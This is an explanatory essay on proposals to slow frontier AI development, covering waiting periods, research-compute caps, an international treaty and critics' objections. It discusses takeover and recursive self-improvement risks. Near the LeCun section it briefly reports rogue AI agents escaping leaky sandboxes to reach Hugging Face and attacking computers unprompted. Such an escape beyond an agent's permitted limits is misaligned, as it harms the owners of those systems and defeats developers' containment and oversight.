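1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
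2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, but the second and third steps need other people to agree. The White House has since supported embedded evaluators in a document called the Accord on Super Intelligence. It has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which can help contain an accident but doesn't slow AI development.

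In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American law. The law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Amodei also wants to stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security have caught up.

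Under the most novel proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the wait. Amodei wants this rule to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding.

### What Anthropic has done so far

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it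 for research on more capable models.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This protects the public from misuse of those models, but it may do little to slow AI research, because a developer can keep using an unreleased model internally. The pause could even speed research up a little by freeing compute that would have served the new models to customers.

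These are real sacrifices. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay can hurt Anthropic and still make little difference to when anyone builds AGI, because competitors keep working and so do Anthropic's own researchers. Nobody has yet measured how much OpenAI's two-week pause or any of Anthropic's steps has slowed AI, and the estimates we have come from models.

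### What a waiting period would gain

The AI Futures Project, which already wanted a slowdown, has made the most detailed estimates. Lifland estimates the delays to the project's two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
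| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms while a large training run waits, so they recover most of the lost time.

A waiting period works differently, because it removes some of the help that researchers get from their newest model. Suppose that each new model requires the same amount of research. Researchers would need six months to build the next one with the help of model 0, four months with model 1, two with model 2 and one with model 3. They have just finished model 1, and a new law makes them wait two months before using each new model. For the first two months they still have only model 0, and do a third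 of the work. They do the rest with model 1 in another 2.7 months. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Model under development | Time without the law | Time with the law | Total delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 4 months | 4.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Model 3 | 2 months | 3 months | 1.7 months |
| Model 4 | 1 month | 2 months | 2.7 months |

The same two-month wait causes a longer delay as AI becomes more useful for research, and the delays add up, which is why the AI Futures Project's second milestone slips further than its first. The wait hardly slows a developer whose models contribute little to its research. If Naam is right that the feedback loop is weak, the law would delay AGI very little, but there would also be less acceleration to worry about.

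The project's figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on generous assumptions. They assume that the 60-to-90-day rule takes effect in January 2027, which is almost impossible for a law outlined at the end of November. They also assume that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might escape the wait by improving its models in many small steps. If Benjamin Todd is right that AI could plausibly be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, a law that took effect in 2028 might come too late to affect the first milestone.

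Another gap is that if a developer can sell a new model during its waiting period, a competitor could buy access and immediately use the model for its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that restrict only internal use from "uniform" rules that also restrict customers. It also discusses a freeze, under which developers could never use models above a chosen capability level for AI research, however long they waited. A freeze would not need renewal as models improved, but someone would have to choose the level and reliably measure whether a model exceeds it.

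Even a two-month delay could be worthwhile. Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, so two months would need to lower it by only 0.02 to 0.17 points. Lifland considers the waiting period helpful for this reason and because companies need practice at pacing, but he objects that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

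### Caps on research compute

Lifland's colleagues propose to limit the share of its compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training to increase capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
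| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (runaway recursive self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments would have to use that time to arrange something more durable.

A one-year delay is plausible under a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from Ryan Greenblatt. It makes progress in software proportional to

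(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% leaves 23% of the original amount. If labour stays the same, progress continues at 0.23^0.45, or about 52% of the old pace, so two years of work achieve about as much as one year would have before the cut. The slowdown would be greater in practice, because AI agents do much of the labour and run on the same compute. If labour also fell to 23% of its original level, the pace of progress would fall to 23% too.

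Karthik Tadepalli thinks that compute matters more than METR's report on Anthropic suggested. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. Accounting for that extra compute reduces AI's own share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half, which would make a limit on research compute more effective. But his estimate depends on how much compute Anthropic had reason to buy and on the formula's exponents, so it is weaker evidence than the company's compute records would be.

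A cap on the share of compute used for research also weakens as companies grow. If a company doubled its total compute every year, after about two years a 15% cap would allow it as much research compute as it has now at 64%. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap, but progress would speed up again unless regulators kept lowering the percentage.

Checking that a company obeys a cap is difficult. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals, and the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. A company could still cheat by renting chips elsewhere or by labelling capabilities research as safety research. Many projects serve both purposes, as training from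 human feedback has.

Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using the legal limit of 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed.

A waiting period doesn't avoid this problem. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Regulators would therefore need audited records of compute to enforce a waiting period. Since these records would be useful under nearly every proposal, companies and auditors could start building a system to keep them before politicians decide how much to slow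 AI development.

elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would prefer to combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more later, when AI does most of the research. They would support whichever was much easier to pass into law.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) questions whether safety research needs to take compute from capabilities research. In the economist Li Gan's model, a developer divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, giving safety some of the customers' compute early on cuts it to 51%. The same change cuts a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

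Gan's result is a weaker argument against slowing down than it looks, because the model limits how long a regulator can delay any capability and so doesn't cover a long pause. The model also assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If researchers are short of ideas or of time to study each new AI model, more chips will help much less. The result is still a good reason to increase safety research immediately, even where a slowdown is politically impossible.

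### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most ambitious detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the present name of Yudkowsky's institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. People could go on using existing models. The coalition would regulate new training by the number of arithmetic operations it took:

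| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest rules begin. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so under this limit nobody could legally train an equivalent model from scratch with the same methods.

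To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations.

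That margin would not last if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two thirds every year. At that rate, a training run would need 81 times fewer operations after four years, and the 16 chips could do in about nine days what takes them two years today. A single discovery could have a similar effect without warning. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold reduction in operations, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

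For this reason, the treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues write that research bans are normally a bad idea and that they are "not excited" about this one, but they think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used no new methods. The ban would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But it would be hard to distinguish a better way to train a medical model from a better way to train any model, and some useful science would probably stop.

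Governments would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed on how to make superintelligence safe. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to disrupting its projects, which would carry many of the dangers of the deterrence plan that Hendrycks and colleagues favour.

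Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets, risk leaks of secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They answer the last objection by arguing that superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and AI obeys its owners. If either assumption is wrong, the treaty would have created an international surveillance system to prevent a danger that didn't exist.

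In 2025 they believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that AI progress could undermine it. Some of that progress has probably happened. Their plan restricts training but lets people run existing models freely. They acknowledged that this would no longer be enough once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, because governments would then also have to control how people ran their models. Anthropic's models now contribute a good deal to its research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need more intrusive inspections than the one they drafted.

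The main obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign the treaty, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. These are judgements about how fast rivals could catch up, but they show how much the treaty's benefit depends on the number of countries that join.

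### Is AI too weak to need slowing?

Yann LeCun rejects the case for slowing AI. He told reporters in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover is science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that developers can adjust language models to avoid dangerous answers. He thought that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

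LeCun had earlier blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI, and called Amodei deluded (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). LeCun has a commercial interest in the dispute, because his company competes with the developers of language models. But his explanation is partly right, since a better sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. It doesn't explain why they attacked computers without being asked to. A developer that relies on the sandbox alone has to build one that can contain every future model.

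LeCun also said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so an AI could speed up its own development long before it understood the physical world. Passengers can trust new aircraft partly because regulators test the design before an airline may use it, so a comparison with jets is a better argument for compulsory testing than against regulation.

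### Losing to China

The White House's main objection to slowing down is that America might lose to China. Countries further behind have a similar worry. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September that his country didn't have the luxury of slowing down, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*. He thought adjusting speed was completely different for a country already in the lead, though he also urged caution about unlimited acceleration.

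Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the work, compute increasingly replaces staff. If American companies cut the share of their compute used for research from 64% to 15% and Chinese companies kept theirs at 64%, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute in total. But the American companies are rivals and would divide that compute among themselves. Parrack also considers the objection that China's government might be able to pool its country's compute in one project.

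Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This effect would end once a Chinese company caught up, so it can support a modest slowdown but not a very long one.

Chinese critics have called the American proposals a Cold War tactic. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep export controls and says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. An American lead might allow more time for safety, but a Chinese official could reasonably see the plan as a request to stay behind. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the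 United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

### Do the limits favour the leaders?

Critics also accuse the companies asking for limits of wanting to protect themselves from competitors. *앞에선 AI속도조절 한목소리…뒤에선 'IPO·주도권' 복잡한 셈법* (권, 2026) reported accusations in September of regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain) and suggestions that the coming share sales had influenced the calls to slow down. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. Warning that a product is almost too powerful can also help advertise it.

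Whether a rule favours large companies depends on its design. Some of the cost of risk assessments and evaluators is the same whatever a company's size. If these fixed costs came to $20 million a year, they would take about 0.03% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was heading for in August, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid most of this harm to smaller companies by exempting those that spend little on training.

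A waiting period that covers only frontier models helps the leader's competitors. The leader has to wait before using its best model, while a company a few months behind can use its own at once and catch up. Amodei's proposal also leaves states free to pass stricter laws and keeps companies liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company that wanted a weak federal law to shield it would not normally ask for these terms. Amodei may still benefit from the plan as a whole, but motives are a poor guide to whether each rule would reduce risk.

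Rules can also burden everyone. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but the regulator's speed matters. If AI models improve every few weeks, an office that takes a year to approve each one would unintentionally impose a pause.

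Companies could act faster by agreeing among themselves, but competition law may forbid it. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work could go ahead without one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

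The lawsuit may fail, since publicly supporting the same policy is different from making a secret deal. It still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint action. A developer that decides alone to wait 14 days faces much less legal risk, but it can't be sure its rivals will wait too. A law would remove both problems, because companies would be obeying the same rule instead of making an agreement.

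### Are the steps too weak?

People who fear AI most have been among the sharpest critics of Amodei's plan. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should not weaken companies' existing liability or stop states from going further, but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices help it recruit and other companies then copy those practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

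Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, is sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows the problem, because the company decides which models count as advancing the frontier, describes the wait as an experiment, and can end it whenever a competitor gets too close. Its investors will probably want it to. Embedded evaluators could tell the public if Anthropic ended the wait early, but they couldn't prevent it.

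Voluntary steps can still make a later law easier to write. Anthropic can learn by trying a waiting period which uses of a new model are hard to block and how much time its researchers lose. If it published the results, others could replace some of the AI Futures Project's assumptions with measurements. It would need to report the pace of its research before and during each wait, and let outsiders check that no team had used the model early.
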